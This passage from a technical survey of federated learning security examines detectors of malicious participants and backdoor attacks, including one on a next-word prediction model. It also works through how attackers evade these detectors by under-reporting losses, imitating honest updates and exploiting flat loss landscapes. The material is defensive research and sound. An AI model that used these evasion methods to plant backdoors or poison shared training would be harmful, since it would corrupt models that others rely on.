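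These two points are the extremes. For a quadratic loss L whose minimum value is zero, the gradient's length lies between √(2Lλ_min) and √(2Lλ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest curvatures. Here the curvatures are 1 and 100, so the gradient's length can vary by a factor of ten at a given loss. Neural networks can have a much wider range of curvatures.

The relation between loss and gradient length also changes during a single run. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, starting at (0.1, 1), removes the error in the steep direction in one step. The loss falls from 1 to 0.49 and the gradient's length from 10 to 1. The model then moves slowly along the shallow direction, taking about 70 steps to halve the gradient's length, while the loss falls by three quarters. A rule fitted to the first step would not describe this later relation.

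### Plateaus, noisy measurements and learning rates

The loss can stop falling while the gradient is still large. If the step size in the same example is 0.02 instead of 0.01, each step moves the model across the steep valley, from a = 0.1 to a = −0.1 or back. The loss settles at 0.5 while the gradient's length stays at 10. A detector that treats this plateau as convergence would loosen its threshold even though honest updates still agree closely.

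The loss can also plateau before a model has learned much. A ten-class classifier that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of 2.3. If its first gradients are weak, the loss can stay near that value for many rounds, and updates from honest clients will point in different directions even though the loss is high.

Measurement noise makes the trend in the loss harder to see. Suppose losses on single examples have a standard deviation of 1, and the server measures the average loss on 100 fresh examples in each round. The difference between two rounds then has a standard error of 0.14, which would hide a true fall of 0.01. Reusing the same examples removes much of this noise, because an unusually hard example raises both measurements.

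Changes in the learning rate affect the loss and the updates in different ways. In the valley example, cutting the step size from 0.02 to 0.01 ends the bouncing and removes almost all the remaining loss in one step. When participants train locally, the learning rate also scales the pseudo-gradients they send. *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (Yan, Wang and Li, 2021) multiplied the learning rate by 0.97 after every round in its main experiments. After 50 rounds the rate was 22% of its initial value, so the same local gradients would produce updates about a fifth as long, but with nearly the same cosines.

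### Round number and gradient length as alternatives

The server can estimate the stage of training in other ways, and each has its own weakness.

| Indicator | What makes it misleading | How an attacker can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the server's own data | An unknown floor, uneven curvature, unrepresentative data | By slowing or damaging the training itself |
| Losses reported by participants | The same, plus differences between participants' data | By reporting false numbers |
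| Round number | Training that goes faster or slower than planned | By slowing training while the count goes on |
| Length of the average update | Noise and changes in the learning rate | By sending vectors of false length |

Gradient length is closest to what a direction test needs, but the server has only a noisy average to measure it from. If 100 honest participants each send a gradient with noise of length 3, the average has noise of length 0.3. A true gradient of length 1 then measures about 1.04, and one of length 0.1 measures about 0.32. The estimate is worst near convergence, where the threshold matters most. Measuring the length at two batch sizes, as is done to estimate the gradient noise scale, separates signal from noise if the participants are honest.

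A server with trusted data can estimate directly, without using the loss as a proxy, how closely the gradients of two honest participants with similar data should agree at the current model. It computes gradients on two separate batches, each as large as a participant's batch, takes the cosine between them, and averages the result over several such pairs.

Yan and colleagues track curvature with the trace of the Fisher information matrix. The trace is the average squared length of the gradient for a single example, with the label drawn from the model's own predictions. In their experiments the trace rose sharply at first and fell once accuracy levelled off, so the same value can occur early and late in training.

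Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, use the round number. Their defence, BALANCE, is for networks without a central server, where each participant compares its neighbours' models with its own. In round t of T, participant i accepts neighbour j's model if

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ γ · exp(−κt/T) · ‖wᵢ‖

With the default settings γ = 0.3 and κ = 1, the permitted distance shrinks from 30% of the length of the participant's own model to 11%. This assumes that honest models move closer together as training converges.

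Fang and colleagues also tested a version with a fixed limit, and the shrinking limit did only slightly better. On handwritten digits, under an attack designed for BALANCE, the error was 11% with the shrinking limit and 14% with the fixed one. In the other tests, the two versions differed by at most one percentage point. The comparison doesn't show whether a limit based on the loss would have done better than one based on the round number.

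### Whether direction tests fail late in training

*Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cosine tests lose their power to detect malicious updates near convergence, because honest updates shrink towards zero and their average becomes mostly noise, which an attacker can imitate. It concludes that honest and malicious updates would then each have about a 50% chance of a negative cosine with the average.

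Cosines can become less informative late in training, but the argument misidentifies the cause. Shrinking every update by the same factor leaves every cosine unchanged. Updates agree less only when the gradient shrinks faster than the noise. In a model that can fit every training example, both may shrink together, so the cosine can stay informative.

The 50% figure also doesn't fit the test that Che and colleagues use, which compares each update with an average that includes it. If ten updates of equal length are pure independent noise in many dimensions, each has a cosine of about 1/√10 = 0.32 with their average, so a cut-off at zero would accept nearly all of them instead of rejecting half. The test would still be useless because it would miss attackers, but it would exclude few honest participants.

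Zero-mean noise does little harm, so an attacker needs to push consistently in some direction, and a running total of each participant's updates can reveal that push. If honest participants hold similar data, the true gradient cancels out when the server compares two participants' totals, so this test works as well late in training as early.

Che and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier with ten participants, two of whom relabelled dogs as cats. Multi-Krum's protection failed after about 20 rounds, and over the next 30 rounds the attack succeeded on 42% of the targeted images. They take this to mean that nearly half of the malicious updates escaped detection. But the attack success rate measures how many targeted images were misclassified, which doesn't show how many malicious updates were accepted. Damage from a few accepted updates could accumulate even if the filter's accuracy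 never changed.

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) measured detection performance over time using ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious participant as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Round | Model accuracy | Detection (ROC-AUC) | Backdoor success |
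|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.73 ± 0.19 | 1% |
| 10 | 42% | 0.63 ± 0.27 | 20% |
| 20 | 54% | 0.52 ± 0.14 | 19% |
| 30 | 57% | 0.51 ± 0.23 | 26% |
| 50 | 62% | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 43% |

The average decline fits the idea that detection gets harder, but the spread across the five runs is too wide to establish a trend. Each round had only five participants, usually one of them malicious, so a single ranking error changes the score by 0.25. The detector also combined direction with length and validation accuracy, so the decline can't be attributed to direction alone.

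### When an attack does the most damage

Late attacks may be harder to detect but do less harm. Fang and colleagues tested this with the coordinate-wise median instead of BALANCE. Four of 20 participants used the Trim attack on a digit classifier that trained for 2,000 rounds. The table gives the highest error among the honest participants' final models.

| Rounds under attack | Maximum error |
|---|---|
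| None | 0.14 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 0.38 |
| All 2,000 | 0.63 |

The early attack left the larger error even though the honest participants had 1,000 clean rounds to recover. The late attack still nearly tripled the error, so a server could not safely stop filtering halfway. The comparison covers one attack, one aggregation rule and one dataset. It also doesn't show whether the damage was permanent or whether the model would have recovered fully with more rounds.

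Yan and colleagues found that training on too little data early on can do lasting harm. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 64 participants, who at first used only part of their data. If the participants did not start using their full datasets by about round 20, final accuracy was lower, however long training continued. The effect persisted at constant learning rates and with different batch sizes. The experiments included no attacks, but the result suggests that wrongly excluding honest participants may be especially harmful early in training.

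Backdoors follow the opposite pattern. In an experiment on next-word prediction, researchers trained a model on Reddit posts for 10,000 rounds, with 100 participants in each. In a single round, one attacker trained the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The backdoor soon disappeared when the attack came in the very early rounds, but tended to last when it came after round 1,000.

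The researchers attribute this to how honest participants' updates change during training. Early on, the participants all teach the model common words and patterns, so their combined update is large and overwrites the parameters that hold the backdoor. Later, each participant's update reflects the quirks of its own data, and the updates mostly cancel out. This also makes it easier for an attacker to replace the global model with one of their choosing, because the other participants barely change the average.

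The best threshold at each stage therefore depends on which attack the operator is most concerned about. A limit that tightens late in training, like the one in BALANCE, is strictest when backdoors last longest, but it is looser in the early rounds, when untargeted attacks did more damage.

### Switching defences when the loss levels off

Secure-CHG uses the loss trend to choose between two defences. In the early stage, the server removes updates with a negative cosine similarity to the average. It then applies FL-Defender, which compares last-layer gradients and discards roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of participants in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. The server gives each remaining participant a contribution score. In the late stage, it skips both filters and relies on that score.

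The server switches to the late stage when the latest fall in loss is less than half the average fall over the previous five rounds, or when that average is close to zero. It switches back only if the loss rises by more than 0.1 in one round.

This rule can mistake a brief slowdown for convergence. Suppose the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.75 over five rounds, an average of 0.05 per round, and then falls by only 0.02 to 1.73. The server enters the late stage although training is far from finished. If measurement noise gives each round's fall a standard deviation of 0.03, the server would make this switch in about one round in five, even with the loss declining at a steady underlying rate of 0.05 per round.

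Attackers may also be able to disable both filters by overstating their loss. The server in this design has no data of its own, so it presumably calculates the global loss from participants' reports. If it takes a plain average of ten reports and the loss is falling by 0.05 per round, two attackers who each add 0.13 to their reported loss can cut the apparent fall to 0.024, which is low enough to disable the filters.

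The results on CIFAR-10 show why that would matter. All figures are averages over rounds 21 to 50.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on the targeted class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 20% | 60% |
| Multi-Krum | 42% | 28% | 61% |
| FLTrust | 51% | 20% | 62% |
| Early-stage filters only | 33% | 36% | 61% |
| Contribution score only | 67% | 0.01% | 53% |
| Secure-CHG | 19% | 50% | 61% |

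Secure-CHG did much better than either of its parts alone, and the contribution score by itself did worse than no defence. Che and colleagues attribute this second result to attackers gaining high scores early on, before anything restrained them.

On a set of medical images, Secure-CHG reduced attack success only from 9.5% to 8.9%. On photographs of steel defects, attack success was 25% with Secure-CHG, 41% with plain averaging and 32% with the median, though the median had higher overall accuracy. The tables don't report the spread between runs.

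The ablation removes whole modules, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Che and colleagues don't report running the same two defences with a switch at a fixed round, which would show what the switch adds. They also don't report calculating the contribution score from unweighted gradients, which would show what the loss adds to that score.

### Losses that participants report themselves

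The contribution score in Secure-CHG multiplies each participant's last-layer gradient by the training loss that the participant reports. Che and colleagues expect attackers to have a persistently high loss, because their false labels conflict with the main task. If x is a participant's weighted gradient and α is the average of all the weighted gradients, the score for that participant alone has the form

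2 (x · α) − ‖x‖²

The full method averages such values over groups of participants. As in Grad-BANT, the score rewards agreement with a reference and penalises the length of x. The penalty grows with the square of that length, and a high loss makes x longer.

Attackers can avoid the penalty by reporting a falsely low loss. Suppose an attacker's gradient and α both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.3. With a reported loss of 2, the score is 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. With a reported loss of 0.2, it is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. The threat model gives attackers full control over what they upload, but the experiments don't include falsified losses.

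Even honestly reported losses can mislead, because they measure disagreement with the current model. In the test that used the contribution score alone, the model recognised almost no dogs by the end. Honest participants would then have had a high loss on their pictures of dogs, while the attackers' false labels fitted the model well. Rare data can also give honest participants a high loss, and Che and colleagues leave separating difficult honest examples from malicious ones to future work.

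FL-LTD, the method in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, relies entirely on reported losses. The server calculates the relative change in each participant's loss ℓ from one round to the next:

change = |ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)| / ℓ(t−1)

The method flags a change above an upper limit as a possible attack, and a change below a lower limit as a sign of an unreliable or idle participant. It applies the lower limit only while the loss is above a set minimum. This minimum is a crude indicator of how far training has come, meant to avoid false alarms when training has nearly finished. A flagged participant has less weight for several rounds and regains full weight if its reports become stable.

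Suppose the limits on the change are 2% and 50%, and the minimum loss is 0.3. An honest participant whose loss falls from 0.200 to 0.199 passes because its loss is below the minimum. An honest participant with difficult data, whose loss levels off at 0.8, is flagged. An attacker can send any update and still pass by reporting a loss that is 5% lower each round until it drops below 0.3, then reporting the same number every round.

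The experiment used handwritten digits and ran for 20 rounds with five participants, one of which falsified its reported loss. Accuracy was 84% with FL-LTD and 41% with plain averaging. But plain averaging ignores reported losses, so a false report can't by itself harm the model, and the paper doesn't explain what caused the low accuracy. It also compares FL-LTD with no other defence. The result is therefore weak evidence that loss trends can reveal harmful updates.

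FedLAW, the method in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, combines reported losses with direction. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It collects the participants' gradients and combines them, using the current weights, to form a trial model.
2. It sends out the trial model, and each participant returns its loss and gradient there.
3. It raises the weight of participants whose first gradient agrees with the weighted gradient at the trial model, and lowers weights in proportion to the reported loss.
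4. It keeps a fixed number of the highest weights, adjusts them to add up to 1 with a limit on each, and applies the original gradients with these weights.

Suppose three participants, A, B and an attacker, each start with a weight of 0.33 and agree equally well in direction. Each participant's weight falls by 0.1 for each unit of loss it reports. A reports a loss of 0.5, B has rare data and reports 0.8, and the attacker truthfully reports 2. Their weights before the final adjustment are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.13, so a server that keeps the two participants with the highest weights drops the attacker. If the attacker falsely reports a loss of zero, its weight stays at 0.33 and the server drops B instead.

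The direction term can offset a falsely reported loss, but the formula multiplies that term by the model's step size. At a step size of 0.01, an advantage of 1 in the inner product offsets a difference of only 0.01 in reported loss.

The FedLAW paper gives a separate theorem for attackers who falsify both gradients and losses. Its main bound on the aggregate's error grows with the differences between honest participants' losses. The guarantee on direction also requires this error to be smaller than the true gradient, which becomes harder to satisfy as the gradient shrinks near convergence.

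In experiments with 200 participants, FedLAW generally did as well as or better than older robust rules. With 40% of participants flipping labels on CIFAR-10, it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the next-best rule. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds, and in the convergence analysis the server makes smaller and smaller changes to them. An attacker who behaves honestly until the weights settle might therefore keep much of its influence afterwards.

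### A controller trained by trial and error

Palit's defence replaces a fixed rule with a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns which actions lead to the highest reward over time. For each participant, the network raises, lowers or maintains a trust score that determines the participant's weight. It bases this choice on the direction and length of the update, the resulting change in validation accuracy, and a running estimate of whether the participant is malicious.

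These inputs do not include the current loss or the round number, so the network gets no direct information about the stage of training. The validation signal is closer to a loss score, although it measures accuracy rather than loss.

Palit tested what this signal contributes by removing it. The experiment used CIFAR-10, with ten participants in total, and five runs for each version.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Detection (ROC-AUC) |
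|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 62.3% | 42.8% ± 5.9 | 0.55 ± 0.03 |
| No validation accuracy | 62.4% | 45.4% ± 5.2 | 0.48 ± 0.07 |
| Direction only | 62.2% | 47.0% ± 4.3 | 0.48 ± 0.01 |

Removing the validation signal made detection and protection slightly worse on average, but the results with and without it overlap across runs. Even with all three signals, detection was barely better than chance, and the backdoor succeeded more than 40% of the time. The paper gives no result for plain averaging, so it is unclear how much protection the controller provided.

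Training the controller also requires information that a real server wouldn't have, because the reward depends on whether the network penalised the right participants and how often the backdoor succeeded. An operator could calculate this reward only in a simulation with known attackers and a known trigger, and the learned policy might not work against attacks that weren't in the simulation.

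## Backdoors, which can pass both direction and loss tests

A backdoor makes a model respond to a trigger, such as a mark in the corner of an image. The attacker wants the model to work normally on all other inputs, so the malicious update changes the model in much the same way as an honest one, with a small addition for the trigger. Direction and loss tests mostly measure what the two kinds of update have in common.

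### The two parts of a backdoored update

Write a backdoored update, in the form of a gradient, as

u = m + b

where m is what the attacker would have sent after honest training and b is the change that installs the backdoor. Suppose the true gradient has length 1, the noise in m has length 3, and b has length 0.5 and is perpendicular to both. Suppose also that the loss on triggered inputs, with the attacker's labels, has a gradient of length 4 in the direction of b. The loss scores below are first-order values divided by the step size.

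| | Honest update | Backdoored update |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| Cosine with the true gradient | 0.316 | 0.312 |
| Loss score on clean data | 1 | 1 |
| Loss score on triggered data | 0 | 2 |

The loss score on clean data is the inner product of u with the true gradient, and b adds nothing to it. If b had a component of −0.1 along the gradient, and so slightly hurt the main task, the score would still be 0.9.

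The addition is small in each update, but it stands out from the noise once the updates are averaged. If 10 of 100 participants send the same b, the average moves 0.05 in the direction of b. Noise from honest participants, if spread evenly over a million parameters, moves the average only about 0.0003 in that direction. The server could easily detect the shift if it knew which direction to check.

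Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can also train a model to contain a backdoor and look normal at the same time, by adding a penalty for abnormality to the training objective. The resulting models passed detectors that measured their cosine similarity to the global model. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight attackers who controlled their own training reached 50% backdoor accuracy, while attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400. The trigger can be an ordinary feature of the input, such as a racing stripe on a car, so nobody has to alter inputs after training.

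A loss test can detect a backdoor if the evaluation data contain the trigger. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) measured how much this helps. They trained a network intrusion detector with ten participants, two of whom taught it to classify triggered attack traffic as harmless. Their defence, RepGuard, checks the accuracy of each participant's model on the server's clean data and compares the model with one trained on those data. With RepGuard, the backdoor worked on 49% of triggered inputs. This fell to 12% when the server could also test each model with the attacker's exact trigger, which a real server wouldn't know.

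Without that knowledge, the result depended on the dataset and on the size of the trigger, here a fixed amount added to several features. With a large trigger, FLTrust reduced backdoor success only from 95% under plain averaging to 93% on one dataset, but from nearly 100% to 59% on another. When Tusar and Sazid varied only the trigger's size on the first dataset, a small trigger succeeded 40% of the time under plain averaging, 23% under FLTrust and 10% under RepGuard. A trigger four times as large succeeded almost every time under all three, probably because a larger trigger needs a smaller change in the model. In a linear layer, doubling the trigger halves the weight change needed for the same effect, so b can be shorter.

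### Why flat losses make imitation cheap

Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, explain why honest participants do so little to resist b. Well-designed neural networks tend to have flat loss landscapes, in which the parameters can move a long way in many directions with little effect on the loss. Honest gradients along these directions are close to zero, so they do not counteract such movement.

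Suppose 20 participants hold equal amounts of data, one of them is malicious, and no honest gradient exceeds γ in magnitude along a certain parameter. The attacker can guarantee the sign of the average gradient along that parameter by submitting a value just above 19γ with the sign it wants. If γ is 0.01, the attacker needs just over 0.19. If the loss landscape is ten times flatter, it needs just over 0.019.

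Flatness also lets the attacker copy honest updates in the remaining directions with little harm to the backdoor. If the attacker's own loss has a slope of at most γ′ in those directions, copying an honest movement of length γ raises that loss by at most γγ′. With both values at 0.01, the increase is at most 0.0001.

In an edge-case attack, the attacker makes the loss landscape flatter for honest participants by choosing inputs that rarely occur in their data. If honest participants held correctly labelled examples of those inputs, the backdoor would raise their loss and their gradients would oppose it. Flatness may also help explain why backdoors planted late in training tend to last.

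Wang and colleagues show that FLTrust can fail under these conditions. For example, suppose the loss is nearly flat along the first parameter, and the server and four honest participants all have the gradient (0.1, 0.995). One attacker sends (−0.6, 0.8), which has the same length and a cosine of 0.74 with the server's gradient. FLTrust's weighted average is (−0.009, 0.96), so the first parameter moves in the attacker's direction even though four of the five participants are honest and the server's gradient is exact.

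### Requiring agreement on each parameter

Wang and colleagues propose the invariant aggregator, which treats each parameter separately. The server averages the signs (+1 or −1) of the participants' updates to that parameter. If the absolute value of the average is below a threshold, the server leaves the parameter unchanged. Otherwise it applies the trimmed mean, which stops a few extreme values from overriding the majority.

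Suppose four of 20 participants are malicious and the honest gradients along some parameter are close to zero. Noise might make eight of the honest values positive and eight negative. If the four attackers all send the same sign, the split becomes 12 to eight. That gives a score of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.6 blocks the change.

The experiments used edge-case attacks, uneven data and 100 participants, 20% of whom were malicious (10% for Twitter). Each cell shows accuracy on normal inputs, then the backdoor success rate.

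| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Twitter sentiment | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 72% / 0% | 73% / 10% | 99.9% / 0% |
| Plain averaging | 68% / 72% | 72% / 44% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 69% / 51% | 73% / 64% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| FLTrust | 67% / 57% | 69% / 47% | 99.9% / 33% |
| Invariant aggregator | 68% / 0.1% | 69% / 30% | 99.9% / 0% |

The rule almost eliminated two of the three backdoors. On Twitter, it removed only about 42% of the excess over the attack-free model, perhaps because participants' texts share fewer features.

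Requiring broad agreement also blocks useful changes that only a few participants' data support. A threshold of 0.6 requires about 80% of participants' updates to have the same sign for a parameter. If the noise in honest updates is three times as long as the gradient and both are spread evenly across parameters, each participant's update has the right sign about 63% of the time, and 20 honest participants would reach that agreement on only 3% of the parameters. The experiments lost only four percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Twitter compared with attack-free training, so the signs must have matched more often than in this example or the threshold must have been lower.

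### AlignIns: the signs of the largest parameters

AlignIns, the method in Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, also uses signs, but to reject whole updates. In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine between each update and the current global model's parameters.
2. It finds the majority sign of each parameter across all updates.
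3. It takes the 30% of parameters that are largest in each update and calculates how many of their signs match the majority.
4. It subtracts the median from each of the two scores and divides by the standard deviation across participants. It keeps an update only if both results lie between −1 and 1.
5. It shortens any remaining update that exceeds the median length of those remaining, then averages them.

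The first step tests direction indirectly because it compares each update with the model's own parameters, not with a gradient or an average update. Two opposite updates both score zero if they are perpendicular to those parameters. Xu and colleagues rely on malicious updates scoring similarly to one another and differently from honest updates.

The sign test can reveal changes that barely affect the cosine over the whole vector. Suppose an update has 1,000 parameters, of which 100 have size 20, 200 have size 2 and 700 have size 0.5. Honest participants agree on the signs of the 300 larger ones, while the signs of the other 700 are random. A backdoored update reverses the signs of 100 of the parameters of size 2.

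| Comparison with an honest update | Another honest update | Backdoored update |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine over all parameters | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| Matching signs, all parameters | 65% | 55% |
| Matching signs, largest 300 | 100% | 67% |

The cosine hardly changes because it weights each parameter by its squared size, so the 100 largest dominate. The sign test weights all selected parameters equally. Leaving out the smallest parameters also removes hundreds of random signs that would dilute the difference. SignGuard, which only counts signs, can miss such reversals.

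The limits in step 4 are so strict that an honest participant would pass both tests only 47% of the time if its two scores were independent and normally distributed. Training can tolerate these exclusions when the remaining participants hold similar data.

### How much of the protection comes from direction

Xu and colleagues trained image classifiers with 20 participants, four of them malicious. They split the data unevenly among the participants, with a Dirichlet α of 0.5. The three attacks in the table below are Badnet, which adds a trigger to training images, a distributed version in which each attacker uses one piece of the trigger, and Neurotoxin, which confines the backdoor to parameters that honest updates change little. Each cell gives average backdoor success, followed by accuracy without an attack.

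| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54% / 85% | 99% / 63% |
| Multi-Krum | 50% / 71% | 55% / 45% |
| FoolsGold | 43% / 86% | 70% / 63% |
| AlignIns | 1.8% / 84% | 0.6% / 59% |
| Perfect removal of attackers | 1.8% / 85% | 0.6% / 63% |

AlignIns did as well against the backdoors as a filter given the attackers' identities, but accuracy was one percentage point lower on CIFAR-10 and four points lower on CIFAR-100. It also worked with 100 participants, of whom 20 took part in each round, and against one attack that optimises its trigger. In that test, backdoor success ranged from 2% to 5%.

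However, the ablation shows that the two direction tests alone cannot explain this success. The table gives backdoor success on CIFAR-10 under the Badnet attack.

| Parts of AlignIns in use | IID data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 2.9% | 94% |
| Cosine test | 3.8% | 78% |
| Both tests | 2.0% | 47% |
| Both tests and the length limit | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Either test is enough to stop the backdoor on IID data, but on uneven data the backdoor still succeeds almost half the time against both tests together, and the length limit provides the remaining protection. Xu and colleagues do not report results for the length limit alone, so the table doesn't show how much the direction test adds to it. The evidence for selecting the largest 30% of parameters is also inconsistent. With both tests but no length limit, backdoor success was 78% when the server used the largest 50% and 62% when it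 used the largest 70%, so run-to-run variation may account for some of the differences.

Backdoor success also depends on how the limits are set. Under Badnet, widening both limits from 1 to 2 standard deviations raised backdoor success on uneven CIFAR-10 data from 1.7% to 57%. Under an attack that keeps the malicious model close to the global one, tightening only the cosine limit to 0.5 raised it from 2% to 64%. An operator who didn't know the trigger couldn't measure backdoor success, so they would have little basis for choosing the limits.

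The theorem for AlignIns gives a weak guarantee. If fewer than a third of participants are malicious, it bounds the squared distance between the result and the honest average. The bound includes 8c², where c is the length limit. If the honest average has length at most c, a result of length c in exactly the opposite direction is still within the bound, because its squared distance from the average is at most 4c².

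Xu and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew about the sign test. One copied the signs of a random honest update, and the other matched the majority sign on every parameter. Backdoor success stayed below 3%. The two-sided limit caught the second attacker because perfect agreement is unusual. Neither attacker tried to get typical scores on both tests. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) argues that an informed attacker can evade AlignIns.

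### Later tests

An independent comparison found AlignIns effective against standard attacks. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 data split slightly unevenly among participants, 30% to 50% of whom were malicious. Backdoor success rates were 3% to 9%, compared with 79% to 100% under plain averaging. Most of the attacks were ones Xu and colleagues had used, and none was designed to evade AlignIns.

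Their own method, FedDAB, measures each update's average cosine similarity to the other updates instead of its cosine similarity to the global model. It also includes past signs in the sign test and changes local training to make honest updates more alike. An ablation without the training change gives better evidence for the sign test. On more uneven CIFAR-100 data with 30% malicious participants, average backdoor success over four attacks was 28% with the cosine test alone and 12% with the sign test alone. Combining the cosine test with the signs of all parameters reduced it to 6.5%, and using the signs of only the largest half of the parameters reduced it to 1.2%.

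FedDAB also kept backdoor success near 14% when 70% of participants were malicious. Its filter measures distance from the median, which a coordinated majority should control, so the attackers in these tests probably did not coordinate to pass it.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested several other detectors under more realistic conditions. Ten of the 100 participants were malicious, and the server had no clean data and chose 10 participants at random each round. The attackers held different data and began only after the CIFAR-10 model had converged. The study also corrected errors in published attack code. Two of the attacks, A3FL and IBA, optimise the trigger against the current model. Each cell gives the share of malicious updates that the detector caught, then the average backdoor success in the last 30 rounds of the attack.

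| Detector | Fixed trigger | Edge-case inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 58% | – / 47% | – / 97% | – / 100% |
| FLAME | 12% / 84% | 7% / 58% | 10% / 99.6% | 11% / 100% |
| FLDetector | 20% / 52% | 20% / 42% | 20% / 94% | 20% / 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 83% / 12% | 84% / 35% | 85% / 61% | 82% / 100% |

FLAME made the fixed-trigger backdoor more effective. Only 4% of the updates it rejected were malicious, compared with the roughly 15% expected from rejecting updates at random. The backdoored updates must have been closer to the majority than many honest ones. Multi-Krum did much better, but the server gave it the number of attackers in each round.

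Dao and colleagues tested six detectors against five attacks. In 16 of the 30 combinations, the backdoor still worked at least half the time. This happened in 11 of the 12 combinations with an optimised trigger, but in only five of the 18 others. They did not test AlignIns, so these results don't show whether its finer tests would have done better.

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences in networks without a central server, where each participant exchanged models with ten neighbours by default. Defences designed for such networks and those adapted from central-server training both failed with as few as 15% of participants malicious, especially on uneven data, and their robustness varied considerably with how the network was connected. In a comparison that used a central server, FLAME and Multi-Krum held backdoor success to roughly 16% to 21%, so FLAME's poor results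 in the test by Dao and colleagues don't carry over to every setting.

Inspecting updates only partly protects against optimised triggers. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers could succeed up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned the model. These triggers exploit features that the model learned from honest data, so removing every malicious update would still leave that weakness.

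## How well published detectors hold up when retested

FLAME stopped every backdoor in the main comparison of the paper that introduced it, but in a retest by other researchers it made one backdoor more effective. Disagreements like this are common because researchers test defences with different data, attacks and measures of success.

### Attackers caught, honest updates lost and final accuracy

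Some papers report the share of malicious updates that a detector catches, and others report the share of honest updates that it wrongly removes. Many report only the accuracy of the final model. A defence can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose 5 of 100 participants are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. On average, it removes 4.5 malicious updates and 9.5 honest ones per round, so about two-thirds of the removed updates are honest. The detector still achieves its main purpose, because it reduces the malicious share of the updates that are kept from 5% to 0.6%.

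The harm from losing 9.5 honest updates depends on which participants sent them. If the server wrongly flags different participants each round, the noise in the average rises by only about 5%, and final accuracy should barely change. If it always flags the same nine or ten, the model never learns from their data. If the server bans everyone it flags and the errors are independent, it will have banned more than half of the honest participants after seven rounds.

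A rule can detect every attacker and still discard a lot of honest data. *LiBRA* (2026) counts the rounds in which a rule admitted at least one of two attackers. Against a backdoor with a one-pixel trigger, Bulyan did so in 24 of 90 rounds. Krum never did, but it also discards nearly all the honest updates.

Final accuracy is ambiguous too, because an attacker who stops sending honest updates also deprives the model of data. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) separated the effect of the missing data from that of the attack itself, using 54,214 training runs on real medical datasets. Each attack had a control run in which the attacking institution was absent. In one dataset of skin images from six centres, the largest centre had 53% of the training data. When that centre attacked, accuracy under the coordinate-wise median fell by 11.3 percentage points. It fell by 7.5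 points when the centre was absent, so the attack itself accounted for only 3.8 points.

The same experiments show that overall accuracy can understate the effect of wrongly excluding participants. With no attacker present, Multi-Krum consistently dropped one centre that held about a tenth of the data. Overall accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than with plain averaging, but accuracy at the worst-served centre was 7 points lower.

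### What defence papers usually test

Khan and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the experiments of the 50 defence papers they surveyed.

| Part of the experiment | Weakness | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Only MNIST digits | About 30% |
| Division of data | IID | About 50% |
| Training algorithm | One gradient per exchange, which converges slowly | About 40% |
| Scale | No test of a large network of devices | 76% |
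| Attacks | Simple ones, such as random noise or flipped labels | About 40% |
| Measurement | No results for individual participants | 96% |

MNIST is easy because images of the same digit look alike and different digits look distinct. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, warn that results on it can overstate how well a model would do on harder data. In an experiment in *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026), FoolsGold, the geometric median and plain averaging all exceeded 98% accuracy on MNIST when 20% to 30% of participants were malicious, so the test could not distinguish the two defences from undefended averaging. When the attackers' share approached half, plain averaging did best of the three, at 81%, compared with less than 77% for FoolsGold and 71% for the geometric median.

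Overall accuracy can also make an attack look milder than it is. Khan and colleagues trained an image classifier with the trimmed mean on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class had ten times as many examples as any other. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% on the balanced dataset. But the common class dominated that figure, and the average accuracy per class was 27%.

### Three defences before and after

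Khan and colleagues then retested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, usually with 20% of participants malicious. On MNIST, with several local steps per round, an attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by as much as 50%.

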